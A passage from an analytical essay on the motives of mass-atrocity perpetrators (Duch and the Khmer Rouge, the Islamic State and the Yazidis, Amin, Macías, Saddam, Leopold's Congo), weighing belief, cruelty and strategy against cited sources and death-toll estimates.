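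Duch's beliefs about his prisoners are harder to establish. One of them was a schoolteacher he had once admired for speaking out against corruption. Duch told the experts that anyone who arrived at S-21 was an enemy, and he did not question the decision. But he knew that many of the confessions were false. He could believe in the party's right to name its enemies without believing their confessions, an attitude some of Stalin's interrogators shared.

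Duch had obvious reasons to shape his story. He cooperated with the investigation and apologised repeatedly, but on the last day of the trial he asked the judges to acquit him. He also said that Nuon Chea had ordered him to test capsules, possibly of poison, on prisoners, and that he had replaced the contents with something harmless. He seemed pleased that nobody died from the capsules. A judge then asked whether those prisoners had survived, and none had, because S-21 executed its prisoners anyway.

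### The psychological assessment

Lemonde (2023), one of the investigating judges, writes that he had Duch examined because "a regime can only function through individuals". He had also told the magazine *Paris Match* that nobody should call Duch a monster, but the headline of the published interview called him one.

The French psychologist Françoise Sironi-Guilbaud and the Cambodian psychiatrist Ka Sunbaunat interviewed Duch 16 times in 2008 and 2009. In the ECCC's *Transcript of Trial Proceedings* (2009), they report finding no mental disorder and specifically rule out psychosis, neurosis and psychopathy. Duch was intelligent, meticulous and rigid, and he depended on the approval of men he regarded as masters, including Son Sen, the party official who supervised S-21. In his youth he had felt humiliated by his family's debts and by the contempt many Cambodians showed for people of Chinese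 descent like himself. He found an ideal first in communism and, after 1995, in Christianity.

The experts also said that Duch lacked empathy. He could not imagine other people's thoughts or feel their emotions, and he had difficulty recognising his own. He told them that he could not be a revolutionary and have feelings at the same time. Party training had encouraged this lack of feeling, but the experts traced it to his childhood and his enthusiasm for the Stoics, who taught indifference to emotion. He also kept the parts of his life separate, which allowed him to be an affectionate father while children died in his prison.

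The experts who assessed Duch attributed his zeal to both belief and fear. When the party began killing people he trusted, including his patron Vorn Vet, he started to have doubts and expected his own arrest, but he worked harder. Sironi-Guilbaud described this as silencing doubt through extreme loyalty. If she is right, some officials who looked like perfect fanatics may have been frightened men trying to convince themselves.

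These conclusions need some caution. Duch was on trial, and at first he told the experts that about 200 people had died at S-21. Sironi-Guilbaud conceded that only long psychotherapy could have established where his traits came from. She and Ka based the assessment on interviews, court and medical records, and video recordings, and mentioned no standardised test of psychopathy. The ECCC's *Ka Sunbaunat* notes that Ka was a victim of the regime, though he said he had remained neutral.

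The absence of a mental disorder would not rule out dark traits, because someone can be callous or manipulative without having one. When a judge pressed her, Sironi-Guilbaud agreed that the false confessions at S-21 could be an example of "perversity", by which she meant denial, manipulation and control. *Do Normal People Commit Genocide?* (2010), by a forensic psychologist who observed the trial, also reports no mental illness but suggests that Duch may have had distinct personality characteristics. The record lacks good evidence that he enjoyed the suffering. The French anthropologist François Bizot, whom Duch had held at M-13 in 1971, recalled him admitting that he beat prisoners himself and that their lies enraged him. That could be cruelty, but a believer might also react this way to people he takes for traitors.

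Alexander Hinton, an American anthropologist who attended the trial, argues in *Man or Monster?* (2016) that both labels are too simple. In his account, Duch reduced people to categories, as everyone does to some extent, and the party's categories were lethal. This helps explain how he could do the work, but not why he did it so well. *Cambodia's Duch and the analysis of a killer*, a later interview with Sironi-Guilbaud, explains this better. She compares Duch with Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations for the SS, and says both men gave up their individual identity for a collective one and became zealous and creative in its service.

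### Traitors and Vietnam

Nuon Chea was much less apologetic. In his 2011 opening statement, he said he had left his family to free Cambodia from colonialism and oppression, and he accused Vietnam of wanting to swallow the country. Two weeks later he told the court that the Vietnamese had killed Cambodians, and that young people should not think of the Khmer Rouge as criminals. In 2013 he accepted moral responsibility for the deaths but still denied guilt.

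Nuon Chea had said much the same before his arrest, over several years of conversations with the journalist Thet Sambath, who filmed them for the documentary *Enemies of the People* (2009). In the film he says that the party killed traitors because they would otherwise have taken over the revolution and ruined the nation. Sambath had lost his parents and a brother under the regime but hid this for years, so Nuon Chea thought he was talking to someone sympathetic, though he knew he was being filmed.

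Documents from the time suggest that the leaders believed the traitors were real. In December 1976 an internal party report, which scholars attribute to Pol Pot, warned of a sickness in the party caused by hidden "microbes", which would come to light as the revolution advanced. Stalin had reasoned in a similar way. The leaders were cynical in private about their parliament. The minutes of a March 1976 meeting, which the ECCC quotes, include a warning to officials not to let people see that "our Assembly is worthless". No comparable document shows the leaders mocking the revolution or the search for enemies.

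Vietnam was a real threat by 1978, but the Khmer Rouge had helped provoke it by raiding Vietnamese villages and massacring civilians. Their purge of the East Zone also destroyed some of their own best troops while they were at war. Survivors fled to Vietnam, including Heng Samrin, a division commander who returned with the Vietnamese army and became head of the new government. Nuon Chea's lawyers wanted him to testify that there had been a real conspiracy, but he never appeared. Some commanders may have plotted against Pol Pot, but the purge also killed thousands of their soldiers and villagers who had not. Those killings made Vietnam's victory easier, and a purely strategic leadership would probably have stopped them.

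Pol Pot left even less reliable testimony. In 1997, while a prisoner of his own movement, he told the American journalist Nate Thayer that his conscience was clear and that he had come to carry out a struggle, not to kill people. He also claimed to have learned of S-21 from American radio, which is not credible. People who knew him mostly remembered a gentle, courteous man. Ieng Sary told the British journalist Philip Short that Pol Pot's face never showed anger, and that he kept smiling at people who were later taken away and executed. He was plainly ruthless and deceitful, but little evidence suggests that he took pleasure in his victims' pain.

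### Racial hatred or revolutionary doctrine

Historians who accept that the leaders were sincere believers differ over what they believed. Ben Kiernan, in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), argues that ideas about race mattered more than those about class. He estimates that practically all the Vietnamese who remained in Cambodia died, as did more than a third of the Cham, compared with about 15 per cent of rural Khmers in the base population. In 1978 the regime accused Khmers in the East Zone of having Vietnamese minds in Khmer bodies.

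Chandler and Short treat revolutionary doctrine as the main motive. Chandler describes a Marxist-Leninist revolution whose leaders copied Soviet and Chinese models and tried to outdo them, and he traces S-21 back to Stalin's purges. Short argues in *Pol Pot* (2004) that the leaders set out to enslave the population, not to exterminate a race, and he rejects the charge of genocide. The political scientist Steve Heder replied to Kiernan in 1997 that the party's Marxism could itself produce ethnic persecution, because it assigned political loyalties to whole nationalities.

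The tribunal's findings support Kiernan's racial explanation for the killing of the Vietnamese. Class struggle cannot explain killing a child because its mother was Vietnamese, and security explains it poorly. The regime expelled most Vietnamese before it killed the rest, but that is consistent with a racial motive, since the Nazis also tried expulsion first. Racial hatred cannot account for most of the deaths, however, because most of the victims were Khmers who died of the labour, hunger and purges that the revolution brought. The party also did not apply a consistent racial standard. Ethnic Chinese died in large numbers, mainly because so many had lived in towns, yet Duch, who was of Chinese descent, ran the party's most important prison.

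The movement's conduct after losing power also suggests that the two beliefs were separable. Pol Pot and his colleagues kept control of guerrilla forces near the Thai border, and in 1981 they dissolved the Communist Party and said they had given up socialism. They never again killed Khmers on nearly the same scale, though without a state they had far less power to do so. But they kept murdering Vietnamese civilians. In March 1993 Khmer Rouge fighters attacked a floating village near Siem Reap and killed more than thirty people, most of them ethnic Vietnamese.

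## Belief and cruelty under the Islamic State

The Islamic State, a Sunni Muslim movement that grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, filmed its killings and published religious arguments for them, whereas the Khmer Rouge leaders killed in secret and later denied most of it. The Islamic State's motives are therefore unusually well documented, but the group wrote many of the documents to impress recruits and frighten enemies.

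### The caliphate

In June 2014 the group captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and declared a caliphate, a state that claims authority over all Muslims. Its caliph was Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an Iraqi with a doctorate in Quranic studies. At its height the group ruled about a third of Iraq and Syria and perhaps eight to ten million people. Local forces backed by American-led air strikes took back the last of its territory there in March 2019.

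The group governed through departments, much like an ordinary state. Its judges had thieves' hands amputated and adulterers stoned, but they also settled disputes over debts and land. Its officials collected zakat, the alms tax that Islamic law requires, and demanded a special tax from Christians who stayed. The Counter Extremism Project, an American research and advocacy group, lists oil, extortion, robbery and human trafficking among its other sources of income. The religious police punished people for smoking, missing prayers or dressing wrongly. Salih and Kraidy (2020), in *Islamic State and Women*, describe an obsession with regulating every part of Sunni women's lives. Much of the administration was dull. *The Islamic State's Department of Soldiers*, from the George Washington University Program on Extremism, examines captured military files that include routine supply requests.

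The group made a spectacle of some of its killings. In June 2014 fighters near Tikrit filmed themselves shooting captured military cadets, most of them Shia, and claimed to have killed 1,700. From August they released films of a masked man beheading American and British hostages. In early 2015 they filmed themselves burning a captured Jordanian pilot alive in a cage. They justified this in their magazine as retribution, saying that he had burned Muslims with his bombs, but the film's careful staging suggests that they also wanted to terrify other pilots.

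The Islamic State did not target most people in Mosul for mass killing. *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, which is based on household interviews, reports 0.60 deaths per thousand people per month under the group's control and 10.81 during the battle to retake the city. The first figure probably leaves out many victims, because families who had fled or died out could not be interviewed, but it suggests that the group killed selectively.

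### Prophecy and strategy

Dabiq is a small town in northern Syria. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, a Muslim army will defeat the "Romans" there or nearby as the end of the world approaches. The Islamic State named its English-language magazine after the town in July 2014 and captured the town the following month.

In *What ISIS Really Wants* (2015), the journalist Graeme Wood argued that the Islamic State's leaders meant what they said about the end of the world, and that outsiders could use the prophecies to anticipate some of their actions. Cole Bunzel, a historian of Islamic thought, gave more weight to theology in *From Paper State to Caliphate* (2015). He traced the group's hostility to Shia, and to Sunnis it considered lax, to an especially strict strand of Salafism, a movement that seeks to return to the practice of the first Muslims. The political scientist Fawaz Gerges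 stressed politics in *ISIS: A History* (2016), attributing the group's rise to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the grievances of the country's Sunni minority and the war in Syria. Bunzel can better explain how the group treated the people it ruled, though Gerges can explain why it found territory and recruits.

In *The ISIS Apocalypse* (2015), William McCants shows that the influence of prophecy changed with the leader. Abu Ayyub al-Masri, who led the movement from 2006, hurried to declare a state because he expected the Mahdi, a saviour prophesied for the last days, to appear within a year. The Mahdi did not come, and by 2010 American and Iraqi forces had nearly destroyed the group. Later leaders said less about the Mahdi and more about building a caliphate, but they still used prophecies to attract foreigners.

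In October 2016 Turkish-backed Syrian rebels attacked Dabiq, and the Islamic State gave it up after little resistance. The group then spent nine months defending Mosul, which mattered much more militarily. It explained in its newspaper that the great battle prophesied for Dabiq was still to come. A sincere believer could accept this, since the prophecy had no date and the attackers were not Romans. But a prophecy this flexible cannot have determined where the group fought.

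### The enslavement of the Yazidis

On 3 August 2014 the group attacked the area around Mount Sinjar in northern Iraq, where about 400,000 Yazidis lived. They follow an ancient religion that the group considered devil worship. Tens of thousands fled up the mountain, where they were besieged by fighters and had no water or shelter in temperatures above 50°C. According to *The mental health and well-being of internally displaced female Yazidis*, a review of research, the attackers executed men, took boys as soldiers and forced women and girls into sexual slavery.

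*Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population* (Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues, 2017) gave the first survey-based estimate of the number of victims. In late 2015 interviewers visited 1,300 households in camps for displaced people, 988 of them Yazidi households from Sinjar. The Yazidi households reported 43 members killed and 83 kidnapped. Scaled up to a population of 400,000, these figures give about 3,100 killed (95 per cent confidence interval 2,100 to 4,400) and 6,800 kidnapped (4,200 to 10,800). Nearly half of the dead had been executed. The others died on the mountain of thirst, hunger or injuries, and 93 per cent of those who died there were children under 15.

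The true toll was probably higher, because the survey could not include families with no survivors. The estimate of 9,900 killed and kidnapped would rise to 12,900 if, for every family captured together that later had a member escape, another whole family was still missing. Of the 22 people reported executed in the survey, 10 were female, which complicates the usual account that the fighters killed men and enslaved women. The sample is small, but UN investigators also found that fighters had shot older women from the village of Kocho.

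The Islamic State defended slavery in the October 2014 issue of *Dabiq*. It claimed that its students of Islamic law had studied the Yazidis before attacking them and concluded that they had always been pagans, not apostates from Islam. In the group's view, apostate women had to repent or die, while pagan women could be enslaved. The article called such enslavement a "firmly established aspect of the Sharia", as BuzzFeed News' *ISIS Says It Is Reviving Slavery Of Women* reports, and claimed that it would keep men from adultery. The group set aside a fifth of the captives and divided the rest among fighters who had taken part in the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Islamic State seeks to justify enslaving Yazidi women and girls in Iraq*. McCants notes in Brookings' *Satan's Slaves* that the group also welcomed the return of slavery as a sign that the Day of Judgment was near.

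If the legal research came first, the leaders had decided which group to target before the violence began, which is strong evidence that they acted on doctrine. They may also have wanted slaves and asked their scholars for permission. Either way, the doctrine determined who could be enslaved. The men who sold Yazidi women also imposed strict sexual segregation on Sunni women.

The group also wrote rules for slave owners. A pamphlet from late 2014 allowed a man to have sex with his captive, even a girl below puberty if he judged her physically fit for it. He could sell her or give her away, but he could not sell a young child apart from its mother. He could beat a slave to discipline her, but not to torture her or for his own gratification. In a ruling of January 2015, which American forces captured and Reuters published, the group admitted that fighters had broken the rules. It forbade a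 father and son to share a slave, and told owners to show compassion to their slaves and not humiliate them.

The group's rules prohibited sadism but permitted the rape of children. Himmler had likewise distinguished between killing Jews for political reasons and killing them for pleasure. In practice, the rules gave slaves little protection. The review of research on displaced Yazidi women cites the case of an eight-year-old girl whom men raped hundreds of times in 14 months of captivity. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, argues that the internal rules enabled the slave economy to run largely successfully until 2017. The rules settled who owned whom and kept fighters from quarrelling over women.

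A slave owner might simply have wanted sex or money, without being a sadist or a convinced believer. The doctrine made a victim available to him and classed what he did as permissible. A sadist could do nearly anything he liked as long as he called it discipline. MPR News' *How ISIS wages propaganda war* (2014) describes a video in which men who appear to be fighters laugh about trading Yazidi women. Nobody had authenticated the video, but the behaviour it shows would not have broken the group's rules.

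In June 2016 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria found that the Islamic State was committing genocide against the Yazidis, and estimated that it still held 3,200 women and children. In November 2021 a Frankfurt court issued the first genocide conviction for these crimes, against Taha al-Jumailly, an Iraqi who had bought a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter in 2015. He beat them and made them pray as Muslims. To punish the girl for wetting her mattress, he tied her to a window in the midday heat, and she died. The judges found that he had intended to destroy the Yazidis as a religious group and sentenced him to life in prison. A Munich court convicted his German wife, Jennifer Wenisch, who had let the girl die. Al-Jumailly's cruelty may explain how he punished the child, but he could own her only because the group had declared the Yazidis fit for slavery.

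### Former Baathists

Some observers think religion was a cover for men who wanted power. Saddam Hussein's Baath Party, which ruled Iraq until 2003, was secular and nationalist, and several of his officers later held high posts in the Islamic State. Hassan and Weiss (2015) wrote in *Islamic State, the offspring of Saddam* that most of the Islamic State's top decision-makers had served in Saddam's army or security services.

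The best evidence for this view is 31 handwritten pages by Samir al-Khlifawi, known as Haji Bakr, a former colonel in the intelligence service of Saddam's air defence force who planned the group's expansion into Syria. According to *Der Spiegel*'s *The Terror Strategist*, he wanted his men to open an Islamic missionary office in each town and recruit spies from the people who came to its lectures. The spies would list the powerful families, their sources of income and any offences against Islamic law that could be used for blackmail, and some recruits would marry into those families. In each province, one commander would handle murders and kidnappings, and another would watch the other commanders. *The Terror Strategist* compares the result to the East German secret police and concludes that faith was only one of the group's many means to power. *The ISIS Emni*, a study based mainly on interviews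 with defectors, also credits former Baathist intelligence officers with setting up the organisation. PBS's *How Saddam's Former Soldiers Are Fueling the Rise of ISIS* quotes a report that other members at first criticised Haji Bakr for lacking a proper beard and being lax in his observance.

Orton (2015) replies in *A Response to Criticism* that these officers had not been committed Baathists for years. Many had turned to Islamism during Saddam's Faith Campaign, a programme of religious education in the 1990s, and the most important of them joined the movement well before their supposed takeover in 2010. In *A Pedigree of Terror*, the American scholar Craig Whiteside drew a similar conclusion from captured documents, which showed that veterans of the wider jihadist movement monopolised the group's political, economic, religious and media posts and decided its direction. Hassan also changed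 his emphasis in 2018, when he wrote about a biography of Abu Ali al-Anbari, one of the two deputies to Baghdadi whom PBS had called former Baathists. Anbari had in fact studied Islamic law and worked as a preacher, and Hassan now thought he had shaped the group's beliefs more than almost anyone.

Haji Bakr's papers are also weaker evidence against religious motives than they look. A plan for a secret police force would naturally deal with spying and contain little scripture, whatever its author believed. Stalin was a Marxist, and his police worked from similar lists and quotas. Besides, Syrian rebels killed Haji Bakr in January 2014, before the group declared its caliphate or attacked Sinjar.

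The group's treatment of the Yazidis is hard to explain as a bid for power. Sinjar lay on a road between Mosul and Syria, so the group had a military reason to capture it, but none to enslave its people, who were poor and posed no threat. The siege of Mount Sinjar helped prompt American air strikes, which began on 8 August 2014. Eleven days later the group released its first film of an American hostage's murder, and the coalition against it grew. The group's leaders may have expected the film to deter the Americans, but if they cared only about power, they misjudged badly and then kept killing hostages for months.

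### What the recruits wrote down

The recruits might have been sincere even if the leaders were not. *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016) analysed the entry records of 4,173 people, most of them foreigners who joined in 2013 and 2014. A defector had given the files to NBC News, and about 98 per cent matched records that the US Defense Department already held. The forms had 23 fields, including blood type and knowledge of Islamic law.

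Seventy per cent of the recruits rated their knowledge of Islamic law as basic, and only 5 per cent rated it as advanced. Asked what kind of fighting they wanted to do, 12 per cent chose a suicide role, compared with 56 per cent in al-Qaeda in Iraq's records from 2007. Dodwell and colleagues suggest that many of the later recruits came to live in a new Islamic society rather than to die for it. Recruits who claimed advanced knowledge were less likely to volunteer as suicide bombers than those who claimed basic knowledge, at 3.9 per cent against 7.3 per cent, but the comparison includes only 154 people with advanced knowledge, six of whom volunteered.

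These answers do not show whether the recruits believed in the cause. Someone can be completely certain of a doctrine he barely understands, and ignorance may even make certainty easier. The forms had no question about why people had come, and it is unclear whether recruits or border officials filled them in. The field for obedience was nearly always blank. The Washington Times (2019) reports that a separate study by the King Faisal Center in Saudi Arabia examined records of 759 Saudi recruits and concluded that they cared less about religious purity than about fighting Shia groups backed by Iran. But hatred of Shia was part of Islamic State doctrine, so this finding does not separate political motives from religious ones. A Saudi institute also has an interest in playing down religion as a motive.

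The recruits had travelled to a war, and border officials recorded taking at least 2,955 passports from them. This suggests that many were committed to something, whether the faith, adventure or revenge on the Syrian government. A set of 431 exit records shows that some changed their minds, including one man who did not want "the military life and jihad".

### Zarqawi and his critics

The movement's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, quarrelled over brutality with men who shared much of his doctrine. If he was far more violent than men with similar beliefs, something other than belief probably explains the difference.

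Zarqawi, a Jordanian, was a violent petty criminal before he turned to religion. Around 1990 he met Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi, one of the most influential jihadist scholars, and the two later spent about five years in prison together. After 2003 Zarqawi's men in Iraq bombed Shia crowds and the UN headquarters and beheaded hostages on film. He probably beheaded the American Nicholas Berg himself in May 2004.

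That July, Maqdisi wrote Zarqawi an open letter of "help and advice". Joas Wagemakers, a Dutch scholar of Islam, explains in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Invoking Zarqawi* that Maqdisi thought indiscriminate attacks on civilians and Shia broke Islamic law and damaged the image of Islam. In another article, Wagemakers writes that Maqdisi also condemned the killing of innocent Muslims whom jihadists had wrongly declared unbelievers. Zarqawi replied that his former teacher was badly informed about Iraq, and compared the letter to an arrow aimed at the fighters' hearts (translated in Orton 2017, *When the Islamic State's Founder Clashed with an Al-Qaeda Cleric*).

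Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, also wrote to Zarqawi in a letter dated 9 July 2005. Power Line's *Zawahiri's Advice* (2005) quotes him asking whether the fighters could kill all the Shia in Iraq and whether any Islamic state had ever tried. He warned that ordinary Muslims would never find filmed beheadings "palatable" and suggested shooting captives instead. Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the Shadows*, quotes his fear that the movement would be crushed without popular support. He objected to the cruelty mainly because it was bad publicity.

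The United States government published the letter in ODNI's *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005) and claimed the "highest confidence" in its authenticity. The Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of al-Qaeda* cautions that the text alone cannot prove the letter authentic. Brahimi says Zarqawi largely ignored the advice, but Garamone (2005), in *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics*, reports that the Americans intercepted the letter before it reached him. According to Long War Journal's *Harmony* (2006), a second al-Qaeda leader, Atiyah, then wrote to Zarqawi much more bluntly and ordered him to change course.

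Zarqawi's temperament may explain why he went further than his critics, but their beliefs also differed in important ways. In his reply to Maqdisi, summarised by MEMRI, he admitted that he had once thought suicide attacks forbidden but now considered them desirable. An Egyptian cleric, Abu Abdullah al-Muhajir, had persuaded him. Nibras Kazimi, in the Hudson Institute's *A Virulent Ideology in Mutation*, calls the indiscriminate killing of Shia civilians Zarqawi's own innovation and says that Zarqawi justified it more by the needs of the battlefield than by Islamic precedent. This may mean that he chose the violence first and adapted his doctrine to it.

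Zarqawi also had strategic reasons. In a 2004 letter he argued that attacks on Shia would provoke them to retaliate, which would drive frightened Sunnis to his side. In the Washington Institute's view, an offensive by largely Shia troops at Tal Afar in 2005 helped persuade him to declare total war on Shia in general. His critics also had different roles from his. Maqdisi was a scholar in Jordan who had never fought, and Zawahiri had to protect al-Qaeda's reputation across the Muslim world. The quarrel therefore shows that the doctrine these men shared did not by itself require Zarqawi's degree of brutality, but it does not establish that he was a sadist.

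An American air strike killed Zarqawi in June 2006, but his successors continued to massacre Shia. Al-Qaeda disowned the group in February 2014. Under Baghdadi, who was then its leader, the group killed far more people than Zarqawi had. Baghdadi had a reputation as a quiet, studious man, but American officials told the family of Kayla Mueller, a captured aid worker, that he had raped her repeatedly. Zarqawi's temperament cannot have directly caused what the group did eight years after his death, though his example may have. Wagemakers found that Zarqawi's admirers trusted a fighter's experience over a scholar's rulings, so his personal style could become part of what they believed.

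Baghdadi killed himself during an American raid in October 2019, and the next three caliphs also died violently. The fifth was named in August 2023, but outsiders were still unsure of his identity in 2025. That year, UN monitors estimated that the group had up to 3,000 fighters left in Iraq and Syria, where it held no cities. Syria's new government joined the coalition against the group in November 2025. According to a 2025 article on foreign fighters in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal, security authorities must continue to adapt to prevent another flare-up.

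By then most of the violence in the group's name took place in Africa. In July 2025 members of its Congolese affiliate killed about forty people in an attack on a church in the town of Komanda. They chose victims who were enemies under the group's doctrine, and they had probably never met the caliph they served. But the same militia had been massacring civilians for years before it joined the Islamic State.

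## Tyrants without a doctrine, and how their death tolls compare

Idi Amin of Uganda and Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea both had a reputation for personal cruelty, and neither had much of a doctrine. Their rule is therefore better evidence of how much harm a cruel ruler would do without one than the rule of Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot or the leaders of the Islamic State, who all had a doctrine that identified their enemies. Saddam Hussein of Iraq was also known for personal cruelty, but he led a party with an official ideology.

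### Idi Amin

Amin rose through the ranks of the British colonial army and was commanding Uganda's army when he overthrew President Milton Obote in January 1971, after hearing that Obote planned to arrest him. Many of the soldiers were Langi, like Obote, or belonged to the neighbouring Acholi people, and within about a year Amin's men had murdered thousands of them, often in their own barracks. In September 1972 exiles loyal to Obote invaded from Tanzania. The invasion failed, and the killing then spread to well-known civilians. Gunmen seized the chief justice, Benedicto Kiwanuka, at the High Court that month, and he disappeared.

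Two security agencies, the State Research Bureau and the Public Safety Unit, did much of the killing. Their agents drove people away in the boots of cars and dumped bodies in the Nile. Former prisoners said that guards had made prisoners kill one another with hammers. Some of the violence was ordinary crime. Agents robbed the people they arrested and charged families to find the bodies.

Nobody counted the people killed under Idi Amin in Uganda, so the totals are estimates. A commission of inquiry that Amin appointed in 1974 documented 308 disappearances and mainly blamed the State Research Bureau and the Public Safety Unit. The International Commission of Jurists, an association of lawyers in Geneva, estimated that at least 80,000 people died, and more likely about 300,000. Exile groups working with Amnesty International put the number at 500,000.

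The most lurid evidence of sadism comes from Henry Kyemba, Amin's health minister, who fled in 1977 and published *A State of Blood* the same year. Kyemba wrote that Amin asked to be left alone with the bodies of certain victims and boasted of having eaten human flesh. Kyemba knew Amin well, but he also had to explain his own years of service. The anthropologist Mark Leopold argues in *Idi Amin* (2020) that many such stories have no good source and spread because they matched old European ideas about Africans.

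Fear of rivals explains the choice of victims better. According to the *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix*, authoritarian elites depend on armed supporters in the army, the police or the secret service, and a ruler can use mass violence to break up his rivals' support. The Acholi and Langi soldiers were Obote's armed support, and Amin killed them before they could return Obote to power. But Amin had no need to fear most of the civilians who died, and soldiers who expect no punishment will kill for their own reasons.

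The killing in Uganda also didn't depend on Amin. Tanzanian troops drove him out in April 1979, and Obote returned to power in December 1980. Obote had no comparable reputation for cruelty, but estimates of deaths in the civil war during his second presidency range from about 100,000 to 500,000. This time many of the soldiers were Acholi and Langi, and the victims were mostly villagers in areas that supported the rebels.

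### Francisco Macías Nguema

Macías won Equatorial Guinea's first presidential election in 1968, as the country became independent from Spain. The country had about 300,000 people. In March 1969 he accused his foreign minister, Atanasio Ndongo, of attempting a coup, and Ndongo died soon afterwards. Over the next ten years most of the ministers in his first cabinet died violently or vanished. Macías made himself president for life, banned the word "intellectual" and persecuted educated people.

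His methods needed little organisation. Guards at Black Beach prison in the capital beat prisoners to death with iron bars, and a youth militia terrorised the villages. Robert af Klinteberg, a Swede who wrote about the country's refugees in 1978, called the country a "cottage industry Dachau". Published guesses at the number killed range from about 20,000 to 80,000. They depend heavily on the accounts of refugees, who made up as much as a third of the population. Refugees had seen the worst of the regime, but they could not count the killings in places they had left.

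In a famous story, Macías celebrated Christmas by shooting about 150 opponents in a football stadium while loudspeakers played the pop song "Those Were the Days". If he chose the music, he was treating the deaths as entertainment. But versions of the story differ even on the year, and the popular retellings don't include a named witness. Former associates also described him talking to people he had killed, which suggests that he was mentally ill by the end. There is good evidence that he was paranoid, and as with Amin, the evidence of fear is stronger than the stories that he enjoyed killing.

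Macías used slogans against Spanish colonialism, took aid from communist governments and favoured his own clan within the Fang, the largest ethnic group, but he had no doctrine that defined his enemies in advance. He killed Fang rivals as well as members of the Bubi minority. A court convicted him of genocide in 1979, but the legal scholar John Quigley, in *The Genocide Convention* (2006), calls the verdict problematic because it is unclear which protected group Macías meant to destroy.

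Macías's fall is a good test of whether changing the leader changes the scale of killing. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in August 1979, after Macías had several officers killed, reportedly including Obiang's brother. A firing squad shot Macías that September. Obiang had commanded troops for his uncle and came from the same clan, and his police went on torturing prisoners, but he killed far fewer people in more than four decades of rule. His incentives were also different, since he had seen what happens to a ruler whose relatives fear him. Even so, the drop in killing supports an explanation based on Macías's personality much more strongly than Obote's return supports one based on Amin's.

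### Saddam Hussein and the Anfal campaign

Saddam became president of Iraq in July 1979 and immediately purged the Baath Party, which wanted to unite the Arabs in one socialist state. At a filmed meeting, an official read out the names of alleged plotters, and guards led them out one by one while Saddam smoked a cigar. Saddam then made surviving party leaders join the firing squads. The film went to party branches around the country. Taking part in the killings made his colleagues accomplices, which gave Saddam a reason for cruelty whether or not he enjoyed it.

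Saddam Hussein's deadliest campaign against civilians was the Anfal of February to September 1988. Iraq was at war with Iran, and Kurdish guerrillas in the north were helping the Iranians. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid had declared much of the Kurdish countryside a prohibited area. In June 1987 he ordered that anyone aged 15 to 70 captured there be executed after the security services had obtained any useful information from them. During the Anfal, Iraqi forces attacked villages with shells and poison gas, took the survivors to camps, separated out the men and boys, and shot them in pits in the desert. In some districts they shot women and children too.

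Human Rights Watch, in *Genocide in Iraq* (1993), estimated 50,000 to 100,000 deaths, while Kurdish officials put the number at 182,000. When Kurdish negotiators mentioned that number in 1991, al-Majid reportedly lost his temper and told them it could not have been more than 100,000.

The Anfal had a strategic purpose, and the regime largely achieved it. Baathist doctrine made the method easier to accept because it treated Kurdish nationalism as treason against the Arab nation. But the regime does not seem to have chosen its victims by race alone, as the Nazis did. Kurds who lived in Baghdad were mostly safe, and Kurdish militias loyal to Saddam fought alongside the army. Human Rights Watch found that troops tended to kill women and children in areas where they had met resistance.

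Saddam did believe some of what his party taught. *The Saddam Tapes* (2011), a collection of his recorded meetings, shows him talking to his inner circle about Zionist and imperialist plots much as he did in public. The American psychiatrist Jerrold Post told Congress in 1990 that Saddam was a malignant narcissist without a conscience, and also a rational calculator. Post had never examined him, but the description fits Saddam's record. The evidence of sadism is much stronger for his son Uday, who had footballers tortured for losing matches. Human Rights Watch estimated that in the last 25 years of Baathist rule, which ended in 2003, the government murdered or "disappeared" about 250,000 Iraqis, if not more, excluding soldiers who died in its wars.

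### Greed in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium shows that mass death does not require a cruel or fanatical ruler. From 1885 to 1908 he personally owned the Congo Free State, which he never visited. His officials set villages quotas of wild rubber and took women hostage until the men delivered it. Soldiers had to account for their cartridges, so they cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted any. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularized the figure of ten million deaths, but lower estimates of a few million are also defensible because nobody had taken a census before Leopold's rule. Disease killed many of the victims. Hochschild notes that the population fell in a similar way across the river in the French Congo, where companies collected rubber by much the same methods, so the profits of rubber explain the deaths better than Leopold's character does.

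### A count of atrocities since 1800

Rulers like these look like minor causes of mass death in the count given in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The paper lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten largest account for 181 million of those deaths (68 per cent). Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million deaths (69 per cent), non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 per cent), and totalitarian regimes, fanatical or not, for 153 million (60 per cent).

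These percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths, not 266 million, because, according to a footnote, they cover only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which make up 95 per cent of the full total. The fanatical and non-fanatical deaths add up to only 214 million. The other 39 million presumably come from events whose motives were mixed or hard to judge. If all of these were counted as non-fanatical, the non-fanatical share would rise to 31 per cent, and fanatics would still be responsible for more than two-thirds of the deaths.

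The cut-offs matter more for tyrants without a doctrine. On every published estimate, Macías killed too few people to enter the list, and he could have killed everyone in his country without reaching 500,000. Amin passes 500,000 only on the highest estimate, if at all, so his victims probably do not appear in the shares. Still, all the events with between 100,000 and 500,000 deaths add up to only 13 million deaths. If non-fanatics had caused all of those deaths, their share of the 266 million would be 20 per cent.

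The comparison also leaves out many campaigns that killed fewer than 100,000 people. The Stanley Center's *Mass Atrocities and Armed Conflict 1945-2010* lists 9,000 to 20,000 deaths in Argentina's crackdown on socialists from 1976 to 1980, 30,000 to 50,000 in Angola's war of independence, and 20,000 to 100,000 among opponents of Bulgaria's communist government. Leaving these campaigns out does not obviously favour either side, and together they would hardly change a total in the hundreds of millions.

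### Who counted, and what they left out

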